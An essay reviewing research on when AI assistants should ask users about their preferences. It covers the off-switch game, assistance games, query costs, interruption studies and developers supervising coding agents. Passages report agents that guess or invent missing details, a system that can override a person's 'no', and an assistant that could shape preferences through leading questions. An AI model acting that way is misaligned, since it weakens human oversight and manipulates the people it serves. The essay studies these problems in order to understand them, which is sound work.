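# The Cost to People of Answering an AI System's Questions About Their Preferences

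## Why does an AI system ask people what they want?

AI systems now do many jobs for people, from booking travel to changing code on a company's servers. To do a job well, a system needs to work out what the person wants, and instructions rarely cover everything. The system can ask about the rest, but each question takes some of the person's time and attention, so somebody has to decide how many questions are worth asking.

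*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told to book a flight to London. The instruction doesn't specify how much the traveller will pay, when they want to leave or whether they would accept a layover. The assistant can ask, or it can buy a ticket based on its best guess. Dong and colleagues call this the choice to clarify or commit. The assistant faces this choice again after every answer, because it may learn the budget and still not know the departure time.

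The assistant can base its guess on what it already knows about the traveller. Suppose past bookings make it 60% likely that the traveller wants the cheapest fare, 30% likely that they want the quickest trip and 10% likely that they care most about the airline. The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the things the person might want. A *query* is one request from the system for the person's judgement about what they want, and a useful answer changes the belief. An answer can also mislead the system. For example, the traveller might tap "morning" without noticing that this includes a 5 a.m. departure. *Answer noise* is the chance that an answer does not match what the person wants.

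The last piece is the *query cost*, which is the time, effort and interruption that one query imposes on the person, expressed as a number the system can weigh. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues deduct a fixed amount from the agent's score for every question it asks. In one experiment, the agent sees five earlier flight choices by a traveller and has to predict which of three new flights the traveller will pick. The flights differ in eight features, including price, airline and number of stops, which is already a lot to ask about one at a time.

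### What instructions leave out

People leave preferences out partly because they expect the AI system to use common sense. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write the standing instructions for an AI application by starting with something minimal and adding a line when they see bad behaviour. This process misses preferences that apply only under some condition. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas for trips abroad, but a developer who tests it only on domestic trips will never notice if that instruction is missing. The process also misses rules that are rarely needed but serious, such as one against suggesting dangerous activities.

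In other cases the person could not have stated the preference at the start. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers for two weeks as they used deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The study looked at requests that the researchers rewrote after a disappointing report. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final requests, the final version had information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first requests, 45% lacked a limit on the scope of the question, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and a third lacked a preference, such as a criterion for comparing options or a format for the answer. The sample covers only three people and their failed first attempts, so it is better evidence of what people forget than of how often they do.

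People also have some preferences that they would not mention even if asked. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls these "background desiderata". Its example is a user who wants a bug fixed and assumes the program will stay in the same programming language. An open question such as "What do you want?" would probably not reveal this assumption. Asking "May I rewrite this in another language?" would reveal it but also cause some irritation.

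Writing down every preference beforehand only moves the effort earlier, since the person ends up answering dozens of questions that nobody has asked yet. It also worked poorly on the models that Yang and colleagues tested, whose accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the instruction listed more requirements.

Whether a system needs to ask depends partly on how well it can guess. Yang and colleagues wrote checks for 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some of them out of the instructions and measured whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as weather warnings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so current models probably do better still. But it seems likely that models will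 remain better at guessing what nearly everybody wants than preferences that vary from person to person, such as a tolerance for layovers. Dong and colleagues argue that a model can't determine such a preference without outside input, however capable it is. That is right about a stranger, but a bit too strong about a traveller whose booking history the assistant can read.

### Systems mostly guess

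Wen and colleagues also removed details from complete research requests and gave the requests to three agents. When they removed only the preferences, no agent asked for clarification in more than 2.1% of runs on any of the three test sets. When they removed preferences, scope and technical terms together, an agent built on GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two smaller specialised agents asked in 2% or fewer. Far more often, the agents answered as if nothing were missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and went ahead, which is still a guess, but one the person can see and correct. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar results. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and the shortfall grew as the conversation went on. In another, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

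Guessing did not always hurt. Removing the preferences alone lowered the research reports' scores only a little, and often not by a statistically significant amount, while removing everything lowered them by between a quarter and two thirds. Preferences may still be worth asking about, because a wrong guess can do more harm in other tasks. A report in the wrong format still holds most of its content, but a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day may be worth nothing.

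Guessing is riskier for coding agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and software on 2,208 instructions for maintaining computer systems, some precise and some vague. When the instruction identified exactly what to change, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended with the right change and nothing more. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates, the figure was 8.6%. How often the agents asked ranged from 1.7% of runs to 44.5%. Some instructions were complete, so asking every time would have been wrong. But part of the variation came from the software, since the same model asked in 31.8% of runs inside one program and 10.5% inside another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first program gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question. If so, how often a system asks depends partly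 on how its software is designed.

### The forms a query can take

The same uncertainty about a flight can lead to quite different queries.

| Form | Example | What the person gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "Which is better: $480 with one stop, or $620 direct?" | A choice between two |
| Rating | "How good is this itinerary, from 1 to 10?" | A number |
| Ranking | "Put these four flights in order of preference." | An order |
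| Clarifying question | "What is the latest you can arrive?" | A missing detail |
| Approval prompt | "Shall I buy this $620 ticket now?" | Yes or no |

Comparisons, ratings and rankings come mostly from research on training. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as a number given to one piece of behaviour, and a comparison as a relation between two, which the person may also call a tie. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a ranking extends the comparison to a larger set of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that people generally find it easier to compare two things than to rate one with a number. This makes sense, since a person giving a rating needs their own standard for what a 7 means.

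An approval prompt is a narrow kind of preference query that asks, yes or no, whether the system may take a particular action. If the traveller says yes to the $620 ticket, the system learns that they accept it, but not whether they would have been happier with the $480 one, which the prompt never mentioned. The system learns even less from a no, because the traveller may object to the price, the time or the airline. The system can ask for the reason directly with a clarifying question.

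An approval prompt, unlike a rating of last week's itinerary, gives the person a chance to step in before the system acts. That makes it a tool of *oversight*, which is a person's ability to learn what an AI system is doing or about to do, and to correct or stop it. A clarifying question may also serve oversight if it reveals what the system plans to do, but a person can answer "before noon" without finding out that the assistant is about to spend $620.

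Findings about one form of query may not carry over to another. A careless answer among thousands of comparisons is mostly averaged out, but a careless yes to an approval prompt lets the system act immediately. A developer who has clicked through eighty prompts in a morning may also have stopped reading them. This tendency, called approval fatigue, need not affect somebody who gets one clarifying question a day.

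### Who answers, and who pays

Queries arise in three settings that differ in who bears the cost.

In training, a developer hires raters to judge a model's outputs, usually by comparing two at a time. The developer then trains the model towards outputs like the ones the raters preferred. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives a small-scale example from a driving simulator. With no comparisons, the simulated car drove erratically. After 30 comparisons it kept to its lane, and after 70 it avoided collisions. The developer pays the raters, who spend attention on each comparison. The people who later use the model spend no time on rating, but the raters' mistakes affect them. They may also want something different from what the raters wanted, which more careful rating can't fix.

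When one assistant serves one user, as in the flight example, the person who answers the questions is also the one who benefits. The traveller loses half a minute to a question and gets a better flight. This is the easiest setting to reason about, because nobody has to weigh one person's time against another person's gain. Irritation also matters most here, since the user can stop using the assistant.

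One person may oversee many agents at once, such as an engineer running a dozen coding agents. In the coding tools that Ji and colleagues describe, an agent may need confirmation for every action, get automatic approval for low-risk edits, or run with no confirmation at all. Many of the agents' questions are requests for approval, and all of them go to the same person. A needless question takes attention that another agent may need for a serious one, and work can stall while prompts wait. If the overseer approves something harmful, the harm may well fall on the company's customers.

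### When should it ask?

In an April 2018 essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This includes trying to find out what the person wants, within reason. An aligned system can still make mistakes, such as buying apples because it thinks the person likes them when the person prefers oranges. Christiano says the system should decide whether to ask "apples or oranges?" based on its best guesses about how important the decision is to the person, how confident it can be in its current answer, and how annoying the question would be. It may misjudge this too, for example by not asking because it fails to see that the person would have welcomed the interruption.

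Eight years later, Dong and colleagues built nearly the same factors into their method: how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort the question takes from the user. The system uses these factors to calculate the value of information, meaning how much an answer is likely to improve the decision, and weigh it against the user's effort.

Companies give their models similar advice, but without numbers. OpenAI (2025) warns in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user meant, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects in the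 real world. Anthropic wants Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make it annoying. Its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, put more emphasis on acting. When only minor details are missing, the person usually wants an attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". If a calendar or a search could supply the detail, the model should look there before asking.

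Agents seem to neglect Christiano's first consideration, the importance of the decision, more than the others. Ji and colleagues wrote two versions of each instruction, one about a contained system and one about a shared or live system where a mistake would spread. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs with the contained version and 64.0% with the other.

That result may lead a designer to drop the weighing and have the system ask whenever it has any doubt. Similar behavior can arise even if nobody chooses it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only a written instruction to clarify either asked about every request, including the clear ones, or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In its pure form, the policy of asking when in doubt is to keep asking until certain, so the system acts only when its belief leaves a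 single possibility for what the person wants.

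## If every answer helps, why not ask until certain?

There is a good argument for asking until certain, even though it annoys people. Under the right conditions, a system that asks before acting will do at least as well on average as one that doesn't, however confident it already is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a robot that is considering a single action. The paper is about whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but its game also describes an ordinary approval prompt.

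The robot has three choices. It can act at once, which gives the person a benefit U that may be negative. It can do nothing, for a benefit of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to approve or reject it. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it.

Without asking, the robot should act if the average of U under its belief, written E[U], is above zero, and otherwise do nothing. That is worth max(E[U], 0). If it asks, a rational person approves when U is positive and rejects when U is negative, so the person ends up with max(U, 0). Before hearing the answer, the robot can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from asking is therefore:

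E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. If the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, the gain is strictly positive.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident, with a range from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better by only 0.5.

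Neth also describes a more general theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. It covers any set of options and any kind of evidence. A decision-maker that maximises expected benefit, and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, never expects to lose by getting free information. So if answers are free, it can always expect another one to help or at least do no harm, however many it already has.

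### What the argument takes for granted

The off-switch result needs free answers, correct answers and a person who is always there to give them.

Suppose each query costs the person c. The net value of asking is then the gain described above, minus c, and the robot should ask only if this is positive. With c at 1, the unsure Rob should ask (8 − 1 = 7) and the confident Rob should not (0.5 − 1 = −0.5). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain shrinks towards zero as the robot's uncertainty does. So for any cost above zero, there is a level of confidence short of certainty at which another question leaves the person worse off. This is the basic reason for a stopping rule, a condition under which the system stops asking and acts. An irreversible mistake puts a large loss into U, so asking can have positive net value even at high confidence.

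People also give wrong answers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the value of asking for any error rate and any belief the robot holds. The value is the expected benefit from good actions the person approves, minus the expected harm from bad ones they approve by mistake. If Alice answers wrongly with probability ε, asking is worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 to the confident Rob. That falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%, the figure Neth also reaches. The threshold is low because a mistaken "no" loses a booking worth 45 on average, while a correct "no" saves only 5.

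The table gives limits for both versions of Rob, calculated with the same arithmetic and assuming that nothing else goes wrong and that Rob books nothing if Alice doesn't reply.

| | Unsure Rob (−40 to 60) | Confident Rob (−10 to 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of booking without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Value of asking and obeying | 18 | 40.5 |
| Highest query cost worth paying | 8 | 0.5 |
| Highest tolerable rate of wrong answers | 31% | 1.2% |
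| Highest tolerable chance of no reply | 44% | 1.2% |

The limit on wrong answers applies when Rob has to obey the answer. If Rob can hear the answer and then decide for itself, Good's theorem still holds, because Rob can ignore an answer that is too unreliable. But an approval prompt gives Alice little oversight if Rob can override her "no".

In some situations, an AI system shouldn't ask at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. Wängberg and colleagues mention trading that happens in milliseconds, too fast for any person to follow.

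Even a rational adult needs to know enough to answer well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, the assistant knows which system the code is for, and all four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and is worth −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the person's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. If the assistant could say which code it had when it asked, the person would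 approve only matching code, and the average would be 2.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything its owner disliked, but it would need so much attention that it was practically useless. They also point out that people make more mistakes when judging long plans. The robot therefore gets better answers by asking about small steps, but the number of queries then grows in proportion to the length of the task.

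In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a penalty for messages. A robot that is certain what the person wants then never asks, even if the person is perfectly rational, and an uncertain robot asks only when the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. The three conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot. Leaving out the penalty would keep the robot asking, but answering would still take the person's time.

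A designer might instead make the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, so that it always has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to ask but, past a certain point, lowers the value the robot produces. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Asking as one action among others

The off-switch game covers one decision. Over a longer task, asking a question also takes time the system could have used to work. The *assistance* approach counts that time directly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. (The framework was earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the "CIRL" in Freedman and Gleave's title.) At each time step, both choose an action and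 receive the same reward. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward, but each reward shrinks by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

In *Assistance with large language models*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger explain that the assistant treats asking the person a question like any other action, so a question has to be worth more than whatever else the assistant could do in that step. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95 and a job is worth 100 if the assistant finishes it now. Asking one question first reduces that to 95, and asking seven reduces it to about 70. The answers have to add more value to the job than the delay removes. An assistant that reasons this way asks only about preferences that matter to the task and tries to keep its options open in the meantime.

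An agent can ask a question without using words. In an experiment from *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated agents, a principal and an assistant, had to collect the right objects, but only the principal could tell which those were. The assistant learned to ask by moving into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and stepped closer only if the assistant should collect it. The exchange was worth it for the pair, which earned 0.4 on average, with 0.5 coming from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal.

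Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to ask a clarifying question when a request was vague. Its accuracy on vague questions was 16.1%, compared with 14% for a version that never asked. When they forced it to ask every time, its accuracy on clear questions fell from 24.2% to 20.5%. They attributed this partly to the simulated users who supplied the clarifications, and current models would surely do better. Still, a needless question can apparently lower the quality of the work as well as delay it.

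An assistant can also be useful while it is far from certain. Laidlaw and colleagues built one that helps a player construct a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. If all were equally likely and every yes-or-no answer halved the possibilities, the assistant would need about 1,300 answers to identify the right one. Instead, it watches the player and starts on work that needs little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation. When it builds a wall too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant raised the share of the house that was finished from 70.8% to 79.8% and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158.

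Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that calculating the exact best mix of asking and acting is intractable in general, though they identify a class of simple cases where it is easy. Most practical systems will have to approximate it.

### How many answers certainty takes

Suppose a system must choose between options A and B, starts at even odds, and keeps asking questions until it is 99% confident in one of them. It can't wait for 100%, because no finite number of fallible answers would make it certain.

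If each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the answer "A" is four times as likely from a person who prefers A as from one who prefers B. It therefore multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by 4, and the answer "B" divides them by 4. Opposite answers cancel, so only one option's lead over the other matters. Starting from even odds, a lead of three answers gives odds of 64 to 1, and a lead of four gives 256 to 1. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so it requires a lead of four.

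On average, each query adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the right option's lead. When the system stops, the right option is nearly always four ahead, but about 1 time in 257 it is four behind, so its average lead is 3.97. The average number of queries is therefore 3.97 / 0.6 = 6.6, or about 7.

If the person can barely tell the options apart and is right 55% of the time, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by only 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, which moves the log-odds by 0.20. The system then needs a lead of 23 answers, and each query adds an average of only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 to the right option's lead. That lead averages about 22.5 at the end, so the system needs about 225 queries.

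An accuracy of 55% often means that the person likes the two options almost equally. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who senses the value of each option with a random error. This person nearly always picks the better option when the values are far apart, and picks at random when they are equal. In that model, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 55% means that the gap in value has shrunk to about a seventh of its former size. A mistake then does about a seventh as much harm, but ruling it out takes 34 times as many queries. A traveller who can hardly choose between two flights would be happier taking either one than answering 225 questions about them.

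Accuracy can also be low because the question is confusing or the traveller is distracted, and then a mistake may matter a lot. But it makes more sense then to ask a clearer question than to repeat the same one 200 more times.

The totals grow quickly when a task involves many preferences. If there are twenty separate preferences and answers are right 80% of the time, getting to 99% certainty on each takes about 132 queries in total. Yet if the system were exactly 99% sure of each, there would still be an 18% chance that it was wrong about at least one. To be 99% sure of all twenty, it needs to be about 99.95% sure of each, which takes a lead of six answers and about 10 queries per preference.

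| Accuracy of each answer | Queries for 99% confidence in one preference | Queries for 99% confidence in all of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 100 |
| 80% | 7 | 200 |
| 65% | 26 | 870 |
| 55% | 225 | 7,600 |

At ten seconds an answer, 200 queries take about half an hour and 7,600 take 21 hours. The calculation treats the preferences as unrelated. A system that has a model of how they are related could learn about several from one answer and would need fewer queries.

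These figures also assume that the system's estimate of the answers' accuracy is correct. Suppose its estimate is 80% when the true figure is 55%. It will stop at a lead of four, after about 15 queries, with 99% confidence, but it will choose the wrong option 31% of the time. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised the related worry that the result of the off-switch game can fail if the system's beliefs contain errors. In an example from Freedman and Gleave's essay, a system that is convinced its owner loves vanilla ice cream may not believe a request for chocolate, because it thinks the owner is embarrassed to have such plain tastes.

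### Asking the same person again

The calculation counts every answer as fresh evidence, but a person who hears the same question seven times will mostly repeat themselves. If the traveller thinks "morning" means after eight o'clock, they will think so the next time too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person has misunderstood the question and will give the same wrong answer every time. Then repeating the question can never raise the system's confidence above 95%, which is short of the 99% target.

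Vul and Pashler asked people for percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. Averaging each person's two guesses cut the mean squared error from 555 to 508, or 8%. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have cut it by about half. When the second guess came three weeks later, the cut was 18%. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) and also found a gain, both with and without the three-week delay.

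The results are similar for judging faces. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had 113 people take the same test three times, deciding whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Combining one person's three answers improved performance, but combining answers from three different people improved it more. In a second experiment, spreading the tests over three weeks brought no extra benefit.

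Repeating a question may help least when the person knows the subject well. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging an untrained person's repeated guesses gave a more accurate estimate. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate, but their repeated guesses varied so little that averaging them didn't help.

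All three studies used questions with a correct answer, which preferences don't have. But people are presumably something like experts on their own tastes, so they would tend to repeat the same answer, along with any error in it. A developer training a model can send the same comparison to another rater, but an assistant with one user can't, because other people's tolerance for layovers is poor evidence of this traveller's.

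Watching the person also has limits. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a robot helps somebody build one of two shapes out of blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second, so the move is at most twice as likely if the person wants the first. A robot that starts out giving the first shape a 20% chance raises that to only 33% after seeing the move, even if it assumes that the builder is perfectly rational. It then completes the second shape, although the person wants the first. The robot can become more confident in the first shape if it treats the person's moves as deliberate hints about the goal.

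### Preferences that change or form along the way

The off-switch game treats the preference as a fixed fact that the person already knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) questions this with the example of somebody arranging a desk. A robot watching will assume the person likes the arrangements they choose most often, but the person may still be finding out what they like. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows for a different preference in every round. The assistant sees what the person did and how well things turned out, but never the preference itself, so it can't work out how a different response would have done. If preferences change, the first few answers may no longer be true by the time a system has its 225th.

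The system's questions may even help create the preference. According to query theory, which the psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed, people often have no stored preference to look up, so they build one by silently asking themselves a series of questions, such as what reasons there are to own a thing or not to. They take the questions one at a time, and the first produces the most reasons and crowds out some of the answers to the next. This would explain why people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, because sellers think first of reasons to own it and buyers think first of reasons not to. When experimenters reversed the order of the questions, the gap in price shrank or disappeared.

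An assistant's questions could plausibly have the same effect. A traveller who first hears "Would you like to avoid a layover?" may end up wanting the direct flight more than one who first hears "Would you pay $140 extra?" Good's theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that learning doesn't change the person's preferences. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. An assistant that aims to be certain could become so by asking leading questions until the traveller settles on an answer. Its belief would then be accurate, but the traveller might have chosen a different flight if the questions had come in another order.

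## What does answering a question cost a person?

Whether Rob should ask Alice about the hotel depended heavily on the query cost, but designers of real assistants rarely quantify it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared public materials on five widely used coding agents and found no meaningful interruption cost documented for any of them.

Answering a single question makes several demands on a person. Suppose an engineer is tracking down a billing bug while a coding agent tidies up another part of the program. The agent asks, "Two files set the timeout. May I delete the older one?" The engineer has to notice the message, stop thinking about the bug, remember what this agent was doing, and perhaps open both files before deciding. Clicking "yes" takes a second, but then they have to find their place in the billing code again.

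| Part of the cost | What makes it larger | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the query | A message that is easy to miss | Time until the person first looks |
| Leaving the current task | Bad timing | Ratings of annoyance and frustration |
| Rebuilding the context | Old or complicated work, a vague prompt | Reading time before the answer |
| Comparing the options | Options that are close or unfamiliar | Response time, ratings of mental effort |
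| Answering | Typing instead of clicking | Response time |
| Resuming the earlier task | Bad timing, a long absence | Time to resume, later errors |

When a prompt is badly written, rebuilding the context can be the largest part of the work of answering it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Such prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. To answer properly, the engineer has to read the script, so a one-word answer can take several minutes.

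Some of these costs come with every query and others only with every interruption. A rough formula is:

total cost = n × a + m × s

Here n is the number of questions and a is the average cost of understanding and answering one, which depends on the question's difficulty. The number of times the person has to leave other work is m, and s is the average cost of leaving and returning, which depends on timing. Ten questions that arrive together add ten to n but only one to m.

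### What interruptions do to people

Timing affects how much an interruption bothers people, at least in the laboratory. For *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had sixteen students correct documents, summarise news clips and search for academic papers. In most trials, a full-screen pop-up made them read a paragraph of news and choose a title for it. Adamczyk and Bailey expected the best moment for the pop-up to be just after a student finished a small step, such as correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst to be in the middle of one. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that finishing a task frees mental resources that the next task is not yet using.

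After each trial, the students filled in a version of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, effort, frustration and similar factors. Frustration was 49% higher when they were interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. The paper also reports a 56% difference in annoyance, but describes it once as a rise from best to worst and once as a fall from worst to best. The second would be a much bigger difference. Annoyance at the best moments was not significantly higher than with no interruption, though with sixteen people a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

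The timing made no measurable difference to how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. Adamczyk and Bailey measured the return as the time between closing the pop-up and bringing the task's window to the front, and their software recorded it only to the nearest second. That measure also excludes any time a person spends trying to remember what they were doing once the right window is open.

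*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interruptions can make people work faster. In the study, 48 people each played a human resources manager with a dozen emails to answer. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged roughly every two minutes with a question, either about the department or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

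| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors in the emails | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes leave out the time people spent on the questions themselves. Mark and colleagues think that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. Perhaps they did lose time after each question and then won it back by working faster. Either way, a company that measured only time and errors would have concluded that the interruptions were harmless, while stress rose by about a third. (Writers often credit this experiment with the claim that people need 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption. It contains no such figure.)

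Questions related to the task caused about as much stress as unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume that a question will be less stressful just because it is relevant. But each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would get used to the questions or find them harder to bear over a whole day. The questions were also much easier than most of those a coding agent asks.

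### Effort depends on the form of the question

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching a machine: giving a demonstration, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing between two options, and selecting the best part of one example. Each of the 144 participants answered five questions in each form. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captions for pictures. Meanwhile, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions presumably meant they had less attention to spare.

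Selecting the best part took the longest and felt the hardest in both groups, and people found it the most frustrating. In the spacecraft group, choosing between two videos took longer than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people rated it as more effort. Comparisons have generally been found to be easier than ratings, but this one involved watching a second video, and a thumbs-up doesn't require people to decide what a 7 means.

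The number of clicks is a poor guide to how much a question will bother someone. The spacecraft group liked demonstrations best, even though they had to fly the spacecraft themselves, while the caption group preferred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Reaction times to the circle did not match the ratings. In the caption group, people reacted fastest while selecting the best part of a picture, the form they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people took longer over those questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. A designer who relied on reaction time alone might have picked the form that people disliked most.

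An approval prompt resembles the thumbs-up question but probably takes more effort to answer. Koppol's participants could see everything they had to judge in one picture or short video, while the engineer with the timeout question may first have to reconstruct an hour of someone else's work.

### People who supervise agents

Most developers seem to think agents save them effort overall. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% agreed that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half the sample gave these high ratings while also reporting a lighter workload. Both can be true if agents take over many hours of routine work and leave developers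 with fewer but harder hours.

Developers gave these ratings most often to making sense of code that wasn't their own (59%), keeping track of what had changed and where (58%) and not knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%). All three involve rebuilding context. The effort also limits what people delegate, since 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more work than doing the job themselves.

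Developers still want agents to ask some questions. In the same survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

These are people's own accounts, and developers have misjudged the effects of AI before. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they took 19% longer. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) points out that a rating of mental load is also hard to interpret, because the load may come from the programming itself or from dealing with the assistant.

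*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used reaction times to measure mental load. People who read code with AI help reacted more slowly than people who read it without, which suggests that the help added to their load. The extra load continued into a quiz afterwards, when they were no longer using the AI. Answering an agent's question is a different activity, but if it has a similar after-effect, a system that only times the answers will miss part of the load.

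*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) suggests that companies could estimate the strain by measuring how long a person spends reviewing each AI-generated item, how many times they have to rewrite a prompt and how often they discard a suggestion. Few development tools record this data so far. It would also need careful interpretation, since a short review can mean that the question was easy or that the person didn't look.

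### Why does thinking feel costly?

Comparing two timeout files uses hardly any physical energy, yet people avoid this sort of work when they can. To explain this, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects what the person could be doing instead. People can think carefully about only a few things at once, so attention given to an agent's question is unavailable for the billing bug. On this account, the question feels more effortful when the alternative seems more valuable.

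On this account, answering a long series of questions gets harder if other work piles up in the meantime or if each further answer seems to matter less. The number of questions has no effect in itself. A hired rater with nothing else to do should find the eightieth comparison easier than an engineer with a half-fixed bug would. Because answering doesn't use up a limited resource, people should answer carefully again as soon as they have nothing else to do or the next answer matters more.

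Economists have a second account, called *rational inattention*, in which people ration their attention according to the effort it takes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this account to model people who act on an AI system's predictions, with mental effort that grows with the amount of information they process. Gans concludes that giving such people a simpler signal can be better, even though it contains less information.

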